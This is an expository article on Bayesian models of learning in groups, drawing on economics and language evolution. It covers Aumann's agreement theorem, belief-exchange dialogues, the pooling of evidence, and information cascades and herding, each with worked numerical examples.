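# Bayesian learning in groups: models from economics and from the study of language

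## What a model of group learning specifies

Bayesian models of group learning describe how several agents form beliefs when each has some evidence of its own and must learn the rest from what the others say or do. The agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating beliefs on new evidence. Economists have built such models since the 1970s, for cases like traders who watch each other's bids. In the 2000s, researchers on language and cognition began using Bayesian agents to study what happens to a language when every speaker learned it from people who were once learners too. The two traditions share much of their mathematics but differ in how agents turn beliefs into choices. An economist's agent usually takes the action that is best given its beliefs, while a linguist's agent may pick at random in proportion to its beliefs, or choose its words by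 how well a listener will understand them.

### The parts

Wolitzky (2022), in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, gives students an example that contains nearly every part of these models. A town has two new restaurants, one French and one Italian. One is better, but nobody knows which. That unknown fact is the *state*. Everyone in town starts with the same probabilities for the two possibilities, called the *common prior*. Each resident then gets a *private signal*, which is evidence that nobody else sees, such as a friend's tip. Tips can be wrong, so the modeller has to specify how often they are right. The modeller usually also assumes that signals are independent given the state. This means that if you already knew which restaurant was better, learning one resident's tip wouldn't help you predict another's. Two residents who got their tips from the same friend would break that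 assumption.

A model also specifies who observes whom, and when. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) represents this as a network in which each agent sees its neighbours' past behaviour. The residents might decide one at a time, each seeing all the earlier decisions, or they might be friends who compare opinions every week. In models of language, the network is often a chain of generations in which each learner hears only the speaker from the generation before.

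Models also differ in what agents pass along the network. A resident might announce a belief ("I'm 70% sure it's the Italian") or just take an action, such as walking into one of the restaurants. In other models, agents send a message chosen for its effect on the hearer, report a single random draw from their beliefs, or produce utterances from which a learner must infer the underlying language. Mossel and Tamuz warn that models that differ only in how much an action reveals can lead to very different outcomes.

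The language models fit this scheme if the fact to be learned is allowed to change. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), the hypotheses are languages and the evidence is a set of utterances. Each learner tries to infer the previous speaker's language, which can change at every generation, whereas which restaurant is better does not change.

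### Bayes' rule in odds

Write A for "the Italian restaurant is better" and B for "the French one is", and let $s$ be a signal. Probabilities before the signal are the prior, and probabilities after it are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule is easiest to use on the ratio of the two probabilities, the odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid s)}{P(B\mid s)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better A predicts the signal than B does.

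Suppose the two states, A and B, are equally likely and each signal is right with probability 0.7. The prior odds of A to B are 1. A signal for A has probability 0.7 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3 and raises the probability of A to 0.7. A second signal for A multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49/9, and raises the probability to about 0.845. A signal for B multiplies the odds by 3/7, which cancels one signal for A.

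Only the difference between the two counts therefore matters, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out for a set-up of this kind in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. If ten residents hold six signals for A and four for B, someone who knew all ten would believe A with probability 0.845, the same as someone who had seen only two signals, both for A. The *pooled posterior* is the belief based on every agent's private signal, and it is the benchmark for what a group could know. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, so each independent signal contributes a fixed amount for or against A, and pooling adds these amounts together.

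An uneven prior shifts the starting point. With a prior of 0.8 for A, the odds start at 4. One signal for B lowers the probability of A to about 0.63, and a second lowers it below one half, to about 0.42. Griffiths and Kalish recommend reading a learner's prior in this way, as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting a given language. A prior can then represent memory limits or habits carried over from other learning, as well as anything inborn.

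### Common prior and common knowledge

A common prior is important in these models because, if everyone starts from the same probabilities, any difference in belief must come from a difference in evidence. A neighbour who reports 0.7 in the restaurant case has evidently had one signal for A. Without a common prior, the same report might come from someone with no evidence who has always preferred Italian food. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let each person have their own utilities but have been so unwilling to let each person have their own probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish also give all their learners the same prior, but they do so to make the chain tractable, since with identical learners the chance of moving from one language to another is the same at every generation.

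To infer evidence from someone's behaviour, you also need to know what led to it. The second diner can infer the first diner's tip from her choice only if he knows that she followed it. The third diner needs to know what the second could infer, and so on. Theorists end this regress by assuming *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is far more than each person knowing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2005), students each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may still think the others expect a prompt start. An announcement to the full room would remove that possibility.

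In a typical model, the prior, the reliability of signals, the network and how agents choose are common knowledge, and only the signals are private. This is a lot to expect real people to know. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule but is wrong about how others' messages or actions arise is a *misspecified agent*. It may treat its own opinion, repeated back by others, as new evidence.

### From a belief to a choice

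Bayes' rule fixes what an agent believes and leaves open what it does.

*Maximising* means taking the option with the highest expected utility. If a resident gets 1 for picking the better restaurant and 0 otherwise, they choose the one more likely to be better. Residents who give the Italian restaurant a 0.7 or a 0.99 probability of being better will both go there, so an onlooker cannot tell their beliefs apart. Suppose instead that the agent names a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth, with A counted as 1 and B as 0. With belief $p$ the expected loss is $p(1-a)^2+(1-p)a^2$, which is smallest at $a=p$, so the agent maximises by announcing its exact belief. In the work on language, maximising usually means adopting the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, as in the 1-or-0 case.

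*Sampling*, or probability matching, means choosing each option with a probability equal to its posterior probability. In *Innateness and culture*, Kirby explains that if language A is ten times as likely as language B, the sampler picks A ten times as often as B, while the maximiser picks A every time. Sampling is less accurate. If one of two options has a posterior probability of 0.7, the maximiser is right 70% of the time and the sampler 58% ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). Modellers use sampling anyway, largely because people in many experiments appear to choose this way. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn, 2023) gives this as the reason such agents entered the literature.

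The two literatures use the word "Bayesian" differently. Mossel and Tamuz apply it to agents that maximise expected utility, which would exclude samplers. Researchers on language apply it to anything that updates by Bayes' rule, and only this wider sense covers all the agents compared here.

One formula covers sampling and maximising together. Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, let a learner who has seen data $d$ adopt hypothesis $h$ with probability proportional to a power of its posterior:

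$$P(\text{adopt } h)\propto P(h\mid d)^{\,l}$$

With $l=1$, this is sampling. Raising $l$ increases the favourite's lead. At a belief of 0.7, a power of 2 gives the favourite a probability of 0.845, a power of 5 gives about 0.986, and a power of 10 gives more than 0.999. As $l$ grows without limit, the learner becomes a maximiser, except when there is an exact tie.

*Softmax choice* looks similar but is a different rule. The agent chooses option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U(a)}$, where $U(a)$ is the option's expected utility and $\lambda$ is a constant. At $\lambda=0$ all options are equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ again gives maximising. In between, softmax does not reproduce sampling. Suppose the resident is at 0.7 and the payoffs are 1 and 0, so the expected utilities are 0.7 and 0.3. With a $\lambda$ of about 2.12, this resident chooses A 70% of the time,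 like a sampler. After a second signal for A, the sampler chooses A with probability 0.845, but a softmax agent with the same $\lambda$ does so with probability 0.81. If both become certain of A, the sampler always chooses it, while the softmax agent still chooses the wrong restaurant about one time in nine. Softmax also depends on the stakes, since doubling every payoff makes the agent favour the better option more strongly, whereas the power rule does not depend on payoffs. The two rules coincide in the special case where the utility is the logarithm of the posterior. Brochhagen and colleagues use both rules in one model, softmax for speakers choosing a message and the power rule for learners adopting a language, each with its own constant.

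### Why a belief settles down

The resident from the earlier example believes A with probability 0.7 and is about to hear one more independent tip. From the resident's point of view, the tip will favour A with probability $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. If it does, the belief rises to 0.845; otherwise it falls back to 0.5. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, the resident's current belief. This holds for every Bayesian and every kind of evidence, because an agent that could expect to become more confident would already have grounds to be more confident.

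Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and by a standard theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges to a limit with probability 1. The squared sizes of all an agent's revisions add up, on average, to the variance of its final belief. If the belief starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1, that variance cannot exceed 0.25, so swings of a fixed size cannot go on forever. The first tip in the running case accounts for 0.04 of the 0.25. Mossel and Tamuz note that the argument does not need independent signals.

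The guarantee requires an agent that remembers what it has observed and has a correct model of how those observations arose. It applies only to the agent's belief, so a sampler whose belief has settled at 0.7 will keep contradicting itself, naming B three times in ten. It also does not extend to a chain of generations, because each new learner starts again from the prior.

### Agreement and efficient learning

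A group reaches *agreement* when all its agents settle on the same belief. If that belief is also the pooled posterior, the group has achieved *efficient learning*. Deshpande and colleagues ask separately whether their model produces each, and the two are worth separating in any model because a group can easily agree without learning efficiently.

Mossel and Tamuz give an example with two agents. Each tosses a fair coin and privately sees the result, and the state is whether the two results match. An agent can't infer anything about the state from one coin, so both say one half. Neither learns anything from hearing the other say this, so they agree immediately and permanently on a belief of one half, even though the two results together determine the state. They fail to learn it because their signals are not independent given the state. If an agent knew that the coins matched, she could infer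 the other's result from her own.

According to *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011), theorists understood convergence to a common belief well, but knew only in special cases whether that belief would be correct. Later work has filled part of this gap. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) cites recent results on which priors guarantee that a group that agrees has pooled its information.

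A group that learns efficiently can still be wrong. Three residents who pool their signals perfectly will pick the better restaurant about 78% of the time, and eleven will do so about 92% of the time. Economists therefore often also ask whether a group achieves *asymptotic learning*, meaning that the chance of a correct choice approaches 1 as the group grows.

### From the 1970s to the 2000s

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). In 1974 Morris DeGroot published a model in which agents average each other's opinions without Bayesian updating. Robert Aumann's "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) proved that Bayesians who share a prior cannot have common knowledge that their beliefs differ. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis answered it in 1982 with "We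 Can't Disagree Forever", and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published their paper on strategic messages the same year. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published the models of information cascades, in which agents sensibly ignore their own signals. Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv published their model of repeated observation in a network in 2003.

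The models from the study of language have a separate origin. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, traces them to computer simulations of the late 1990s in which artificial learners taught each other, a process later called *iterated learning*. It was hard to tell what biases were built into those learners. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, replaced them with Bayesian learners, whose biases are explicit in the prior. The fuller version of that work came out in 2007, as did a paper by Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths whose learners maximise posterior probability instead of sampling from the posterior.

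## Agents who state their beliefs to each other

Economists first studied agents who tell each other exactly what they believe. Suppose Bob and Carly share a prior but have seen different evidence, and each honestly states a probability for the same claim without giving reasons. If they keep exchanging probabilities this way, their probabilities must end up equal. The probability they settle on may still not reflect much of what they know between them.

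### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. He published the result "with some diffidence" because the proof is very short once the framework is in place.

In this framework a state is a complete description of how things might be, including what each person has observed. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the Italian restaurant is better. Bob's possible signals divide the states into cells. He learns which cell the true state is in, but he can't tell apart the states inside it. This division is his *information partition*. Carly has her own, and each knows the other's.

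To find what is common knowledge, start at the true state and add every other state in Bob's cell, since he can't rule those out. Around each state you now have, add the rest of Carly's cell, since she couldn't rule those out if that state were the true one. Keep alternating until nothing new comes in, and call the resulting set $C$. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in $C$. The proof then takes four steps:

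1. $C$ consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, because adding one state of a cell brings in the rest.
2. If it is common knowledge that Bob's posterior for event $A$ is $q_B$, then his posterior is $q_B$ in each of those cells. So for each cell $K$, $P(A\cap K)=q_B\,P(K)$.
3. Adding up over the cells gives $P(A\cap C)=q_B\,P(C)$, which means $q_B=P(A\mid C)$.
4. The same steps for Carly's cells give $q_C=P(A\mid C)$, so $q_B=q_C$.

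Both posteriors equal the probability that someone would assign if they knew only what is common knowledge. The last step requires the common prior because it uses the same $P$ for both people.

Exact common knowledge is a strong assumption, but the conclusion still holds approximately under a weaker one. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) defines an approximate version of common knowledge, measured by two numbers, and proves a limit on how far apart the posteriors can then be.

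Economists care about the theorem partly because of its implications for trade. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey that shares its title with Aumann's paper, describes an extension to bets. Two risk-neutral people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from betting against each other. If real traders met these conditions, purely speculative trade would be hard to explain.

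### Taking turns until agreement

Aumann's theorem applies once the posteriors are common knowledge, but it doesn't explain how they become common knowledge. In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described a process in which two people take turns announcing their current posteriors, and each updates on the other's announcement. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates their result that, if the number of states is finite, the two posteriors always stop changing after finitely many announcements and are then equal.

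Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. The event is {3, 4}. Bob's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Carly's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1, so the event is false. Liang has both speak at once in each round, but the logic is easier to follow if they take turns, starting with Bob.

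| Announcement | What it publicly rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Carly: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 4, where he would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Carly: 1/3 | nothing | 1 to 3 |

Before anyone speaks, Bob knows that Carly's posterior is 1/2, because the three states he considers possible all lie in the same cell of her partition. Carly knows that Bob's posterior is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 in either of the cells he might have. They still disagree. Aumann gives a similar four-state example to show that the theorem fails when people merely know each other's posteriors.

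The first two announcements rule out only states that Bob and Carly had both excluded privately, but they change what Carly can infer from Bob's next announcement. If Bob's cell were {4, 5, 6}, he would have learned from Carly's announcement of 1/2 that the state was 4, and he would have announced 1. When he repeats 1/3 instead, she learns that the state isn't 4 and lowers her probability to 1/3.

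The process must stop because there are finitely many states to rule out. Once each person has spoken in turn without ruling anything out, no later announcement will either. Anyone could then have predicted both announcements from public information, so the posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. According to Liang, the process takes fewer than $n_1+n_2$ steps, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cells in the two partitions, so it takes fewer than six here.

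Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that when two people tell each other their beliefs, one can keep stating one probability and the other a different one for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. In 2023 they proved that any finite sequence of opinions could open a conversation between two perfect Bayesians, unless one person claims certainty and the other does not immediately adopt the same opinion. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice and then move to 3/4. A transcript of an argument therefore can't by itself show that the speakers were irrational. To test the theory, you would also need to know their prior and what each of them could have observed.

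Exchanging beliefs does not always bring the parties closer to the truth. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists each start by assigning a probability of 75% to a proposition that is false. After their separate experiments, one is at 86% and the other at 71%. They exchange estimates and agree on 78%, which is further from the truth than their initial 75%. Bayesian updating improves accuracy on average over the prior, but it can reduce it in a single unlucky case.

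### When the agreed belief is the pooled posterior

In the nine-state example, Bob and Carly end up with the same probability for the event as if they had shown each other their evidence. Their two cells have states 1, 2 and 3 in common, and the event has probability 1/3 given those states.

In the earlier case of two fair coins, by contrast, stating their beliefs does not help Bob and Carly work out whether the coins match. Each would say 1/2 whichever side they saw, so neither announcement rules anything out. Both stay at 1/2, while the pooled posterior is 0 or 1. Their stated opinions convey none of what they know, whereas the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

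Stated beliefs do carry all the evidence when signals are independent given the state of interest. Take a question with two possible answers. Bob's posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of his signal, and Carly's have the same form. Multiplying the two therefore counts the prior twice, and dividing by it once corrects this:

$$\text{pooled odds}=\frac{\text{Bob's odds}\times\text{Carly's odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

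Suppose the prior for the Italian restaurant is 0.8 and each person has one tip in its favour, right with probability 0.7. Each then has odds of 28/3, a belief of about 0.90. The pooled odds are $(28/3)^2/4\approx 21.8$, a belief of about 0.96, and either person can work this out from the other's stated belief alone. Deshpande and colleagues credit DeMarzo and Skiadas (1999) and Ostrovsky (2012) with the general result that, under this independence, agents who keep revealing their posteriors converge on the pooled posterior.

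The formula fails for the coins because they are not independent given the answer. Heads is equally likely whether or not the coins match, so the likelihood ratio from Bob's coin alone is 1. The formula then gives odds of 1, although the two coins together determine the answer.

In work on markets, the corresponding condition is separability. A security is separable if, under every prior, any valuation that all traders settle on matches the one their pooled information would give. A security that pays out when the coins match is not separable. *Updating Awareness* covers traders who have not thought of every relevant possibility. If they can always consider enough new possibilities to make sense of each other's announcements, they eventually agree. If the security is also separable, they agree on the correct price.

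A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains why Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis considered cases like the coin example rare. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.51, Bob says 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so his coin can be inferred from his report. The signals are still not independent given the answer, so independence is sufficient for pooling but not necessary. However, this works only if reports are exact. If Bob rounds to the nearest tenth, he says 0.5 either way, and pooling fails again. People rarely state beliefs to two decimal places, so for them, cases close to the exact one are probably just as bad.

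The same review gives a more everyday example. A coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Two people each see one flip, but neither knows whether they saw the same one. If both saw heads, each starts out 90% confident that the coin favors heads, and after talking they settle on about 94%. The pooled posterior is 90% if they saw the same flip and about 99% if they saw different ones. They can't tell from each other's stated beliefs which case they are in, so their compromise is wrong in both.

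More recent guarantees do not require independence. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) prove that two Bayesians who reach agreement predict at least as accurately, on average, as the best linear function of their combined evidence, whatever their common prior. The coin example is consistent with this, since no linear function of the two results beats a constant guess of 1/2. To guarantee more, they assume a *weak learning* condition, which says that if a predictor using both parties' evidence beats a constant guess, some predictor using only one party's evidence must also beat it, at least slightly. The coins fail this condition because neither result alone improves on the constant guess.

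### The common prior and honest reports

Much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem concerns its assumption of a common prior. Suppose Bob's prior for the Italian restaurant is 0.5 and Carly's is 0.8, and each knows the other's. Each then gets one tip in the restaurant's favour. Bob says 0.70 and Carly says 0.90, and each can work out the other's tip. Bob moves to about 0.84 and Carly to about 0.96. Both have now used all the evidence, so they know that they still disagree and that further talk won't change this.

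Aumann took the case for a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) extends this with an argument from Cowen and Hanson. If two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, such as their friends or teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so their apparent priors are really posteriors after different experiences. The earliest cause might be their genes, but it is hard to say why you should trust an opinion that you would have rejected if your genes had been different.

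This is a reasonable argument that people should treat their own priors with suspicion, but it does little to show that they share a prior. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, and that one might count this as evidence against Harsanyi. He also suggested that they may disagree because each suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

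The philosopher Harvey Lederman identifies four unstated assumptions that the theorem's proof needs in addition to a common prior. It must be common knowledge which prior people share, that each person updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that each person updates only on truths. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these in natural ways can allow people to agree to disagree.

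Another reply is to do without the prior. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider a doctor and a predictive model that exchange estimates about a new case every day and later learn the outcome. They require only that each party be calibrated within the conversation. For example, on the days when the model predicts 0.7 after the doctor has given 0.4, the event should happen 70% of the time. This is enough for the two to reach approximate agreement quickly on most days. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the requirement automatically, and an algorithm with no prior can meet it too.

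This reply requires the parties to have a long record of similar cases with known outcomes, so it doesn't help with one-off disputes such as whether capitalism is better than socialism. Calibration also doesn't ensure that the parties use their evidence, since two parties who both ignore it and always state the long-run average are calibrated and agree. *Collaborative Prediction* therefore requires each party, within the conversation, to predict at least as well as the best of a given class of predictors that use that party's evidence.

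These models need a separate assumption that agents report their beliefs honestly. In Aumann's account, two people reach common knowledge when they "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". An agent penalized by the square of its report's error does best to state its true belief, at least if it cares only about that one report. An agent that gains by moving the listener's belief has a reason to misreport its own, and economists study such agents with different models.

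### The cost of reaching agreement

A guarantee of eventual agreement would mean little if the conversation took longer than a lifetime. Aaronson expected to find that this was why honest people go on disagreeing, and found instead that the exchange can be short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap between beliefs that you are willing to tolerate, and $\delta$ the probability of a larger gap. Then at most

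$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

announcements are needed, however much each person knows. For beliefs within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75, that is 64 announcements. For a gap of 0.1 with probability 0.9, it is 1,000.

The proof tracks the average of the squared belief, taken over the prior. When Carly hears Bob's number and updates, this average rises from its value for his announced belief by the average squared difference between his belief and her new one. As long as the two beliefs differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, each announcement adds more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. A probability squared can't exceed 1, so there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such announcements.

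The parties don't need to send exact numbers. Aaronson imagines an onlooker who shares their prior and hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own. If each speaker says only whether their belief is well above, well below or close to the onlooker's, the number of messages still grows in proportion to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, though with a much larger constant.

The same mathematics shows how little these exchanges resemble ordinary argument. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. A listener who knows nothing about their evidence except these two estimates should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas in real life most of us would guess 10% or 15%. Aaronson says that Alice should also expect 90%, but that is too strong, because in the nine-state example Bob says 1/3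 while knowing that Carly will answer 1/2.

These bounds limit only the number of messages, and computing each message is much harder. Aaronson gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power could imitate the Bayesian conversation, but its running time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. That quantity is about 262,000 when $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.25, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical. The bounds also apply to approximate agreement with high probability. Exact agreement can take far longer, and over infinite state spaces even infinitely many messages may not be enough. In an example from *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021), the agents reach full consensus only after two successive infinite runs of messages, followed by two more rounds.

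A forum post, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, raises a more practical objection. To learn anything from Carly's number, Bob has to know exactly what she might have observed, she has to know that he knows, and one mistake ruins the rest of the exchange. It would be easier to tell each other the evidence. The objection seems right where people can do that, since they reach the pooled posterior immediately and don't have to worry about matching coins. Exchanging beliefs makes more sense when the evidence is hard to share, as in two examples from *Collaborative Prediction*: a doctor's impression of a patient's mood, and medical records that the law forbids a hospital to disclose.

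Sometimes the parties only need to agree on what to do. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, calibrated parties who exchange numbers come within $\varepsilon$ of each other on all but a fraction $\delta$ of days after at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. If they instead name the action they think best, the limit falls to $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$, where agreement means that each considers the other's choice at most $\varepsilon$ worse than their own. When both tolerances are 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds for actions and 1,000 for numbers.

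That speed depends on the tolerance. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines agents who name their preferred actions until they agree, and compares the number of bits they exchange with the fewest any method would need. The agents may exchange arbitrarily many bits even on problems that a short, well-designed exchange would solve. The guaranteed benefit of agreeing also shrinks exponentially as the number of bits the problem requires grows.

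## Agents who act in turn and see earlier choices

A person's choice between two restaurants reveals less of their evidence than an exact statement of their belief would. Two papers from 1992 model what happens in a group whose members see only each other's choices. In both, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, after seeing every earlier choice, unlike friends who observe each other repeatedly.

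### Two models of herding

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, begins with a hundred people choosing between restaurants A and B. The prior probability that A is better is 51%. Each person also has one tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person with the tip for A chooses first, and she goes to A. The next person's tip for B cancels hers, so he falls back on the prior and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either tip, so the person behind him learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All hundred end up at A, although anyone who knew all the tips would be practically certain that B was better.

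Banerjee's formal model is less like a choice between two restaurants. The options are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and only one of them pays anything. A fraction $\alpha$ of people get a signal that names a point. It names the right one with probability $\beta$ and otherwise a random one. People without a signal copy an earlier choice if they can. Suppose two people have chosen the same point and the next person's signal names a different one. She should still follow them. The first of the two had a signal as good as hers, and a second person is more likely to end up at the same point if it is the right one. A herd therefore forms on a wrong point if someone without a signal starts copying before anyone has found the right one. The chance that nobody ever finds it, however large the population, is

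$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

If half of the people have signals and half of those signals are right, this is one third. If the same people had chosen without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter would have found the right point.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, use a simpler set-up for their main example. There are two options, the prior is even, everyone has a signal, and anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin. Herds form because two options are too few to express what people know. In Banerjee's model there are infinitely many options, but only the exact right one is rewarded, so nobody gains by moving a little towards their own signal. Banerjee is mainly interested in the harm that followers do to the people behind them, while Bikhchandani and his co-authors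 are mainly interested in how easily a herd can break up.

### Why the third diner ignores her own tip

In the two-option model with tips that are right with probability 0.7, Ann chooses first and follows her tip because she has no other information. Bob sees her choice and can infer her tip. If his own tip agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it doesn't, the two tips cancel and he tosses a coin.

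Carly chooses third. If Ann and Bob went to different restaurants, they must have had opposite tips, because Bob would have joined Ann if his tip had agreed with hers. Their choices cancel, and Carly is in the position Ann was in. If both went to the Italian, Carly knows that Ann had a tip for it and that Bob probably did too. Before she considers her own tip, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of the Italian. A tip for the French restaurant multiplies them by 3/7, which leaves 1.3 to 1, so she goes to the Italian anyway. She is in an information cascade because she would go there with either tip. Dan, who is fourth, learns nothing from her choice, so he faces the same odds and goes to the Italian too, as does everyone after him.

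If each tip is right with probability $p$, we can find the chance that the cascade is right by considering the diners in pairs.

- Both go to the better restaurant if Ann's tip is right and Bob either has a right tip or has a wrong one and a lucky toss. This has probability $p\left(p+\tfrac{1-p}{2}\right)=\tfrac{p(1+p)}{2}$.
- Both go to the worse one with probability $\tfrac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2}$, by the same reasoning.
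- They split with probability $p(1-p)$, and the next pair starts afresh.

Pairs keep arriving until one agrees, so the chance of a correct cascade is the chance that a pair agrees on the better restaurant, divided by the chance that it agrees at all:

$$P(\text{correct cascade})=\frac{p(1+p)/2}{1-p(1-p)}=\frac{p(1+p)}{2-2p+2p^2}$$

At $p=0.7$ this is 0.595/0.79, or about 0.75. Ann is right 70% of the time on her own, so people far down the line are right only about five percentage points more often than she is. Three residents who pooled their tips would be right 78% of the time.

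Cascades also start early. With these tips, the chance that no cascade has started is 21% after two diners and about 4% after four. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that even if tips are barely better than guesses, the chance is below 0.1% after ten people.

Part of the loss comes from Bob's coin flip, which can make him seem to agree with Ann when his tip favoured the other restaurant. If everyone followed their own tip when indifferent, a cascade would start only once one restaurant led by two real tips, and it would be right with probability $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, or 0.845. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their later survey, overconfident people can help a group for a similar reason. They act on their own evidence when others would copy, so everyone behind them can learn from their choices.

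Giving one person better information can make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's tip is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is still right 70% of the time. Bob and all the others now follow Ann even when their own tips disagree, so the whole town is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Some courts have rules that avoid this problem. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and courts in the US Navy use a similar order today.

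The outcome is very different if people can see one another's tips. Someone may still go against their own tip, but the next person can count it anyway. After 100 diners, tips for the better restaurant will typically outnumber the others by about 40, making the odds in its favor roughly 500 trillion to one. When only choices are visible, the odds stay at 3 to 1 once a cascade has started. Wolitzky points out that rational people in a herd know this, so they do not become more convinced as it grows. A naive onlooker who counted every diner as new evidence would soon be almost certain.

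### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can break it. Suppose everyone is going to the Italian restaurant when a newspaper recommends the French one, and readers know that its reviews are right 60% of the time. The review is less reliable than a friend's tip, but it still lowers the public odds in favor of the Italian restaurant from about 3 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A diner with a tip for the French restaurant will now go there, so choices depend on tips again. Any review that is right more than about 57% of the time would have this effect, however many people had joined the herd.

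After a cascade breaks, people go back to using their own tips until a new cascade forms, which may favour the same restaurant. Still, occasional public evidence makes the correct cascade more likely. In an example from the 1992 paper, signals are right 75% of the time, and without public evidence the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

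A crowd can switch options merely because people suspect that the better option has changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues suppose that signals are right 90% of the time and that, after the hundredth person, there is a 10% chance that the better option is redrawn at random. The better option then changes with probability 0.05, but the crowd switches with probability just over 0.09. They use this to explain fads, in which behaviour changes more often than the better option does.

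The size of this effect depends on how accurate the signals are and how likely a fresh draw is. If signals were right only 70% of the time, a one-in-ten chance of a fresh draw would not change anyone's choice, since a person with a contrary signal would still put the odds at about 1.15 to 1 in favour of the herd's choice. The chance of a fresh draw would have to exceed about 21% for people to start using their own signals again.

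### The case for the model

By 1992, economists had already suggested that people conform because others may punish those who deviate, because they may gain from using the same product as everyone else, or because they may simply like to fit in. Bikhchandani and his co-authors argued that these pressures get stronger as more people conform, so they can't easily explain why a habit shared by a whole society sometimes collapses after a small shock. A cascade doesn't get stronger as more people join, because nobody after the first few people adds any evidence.

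The model also produces poor results for the group even though nobody in it makes a mistake in reasoning, wants to conform or fears punishment. Carly makes the best choice she can, but that choice hides her tip from everyone behind her, and she has no reason to consider the harm this does to them. Banerjee calls this harm the *herd externality*.

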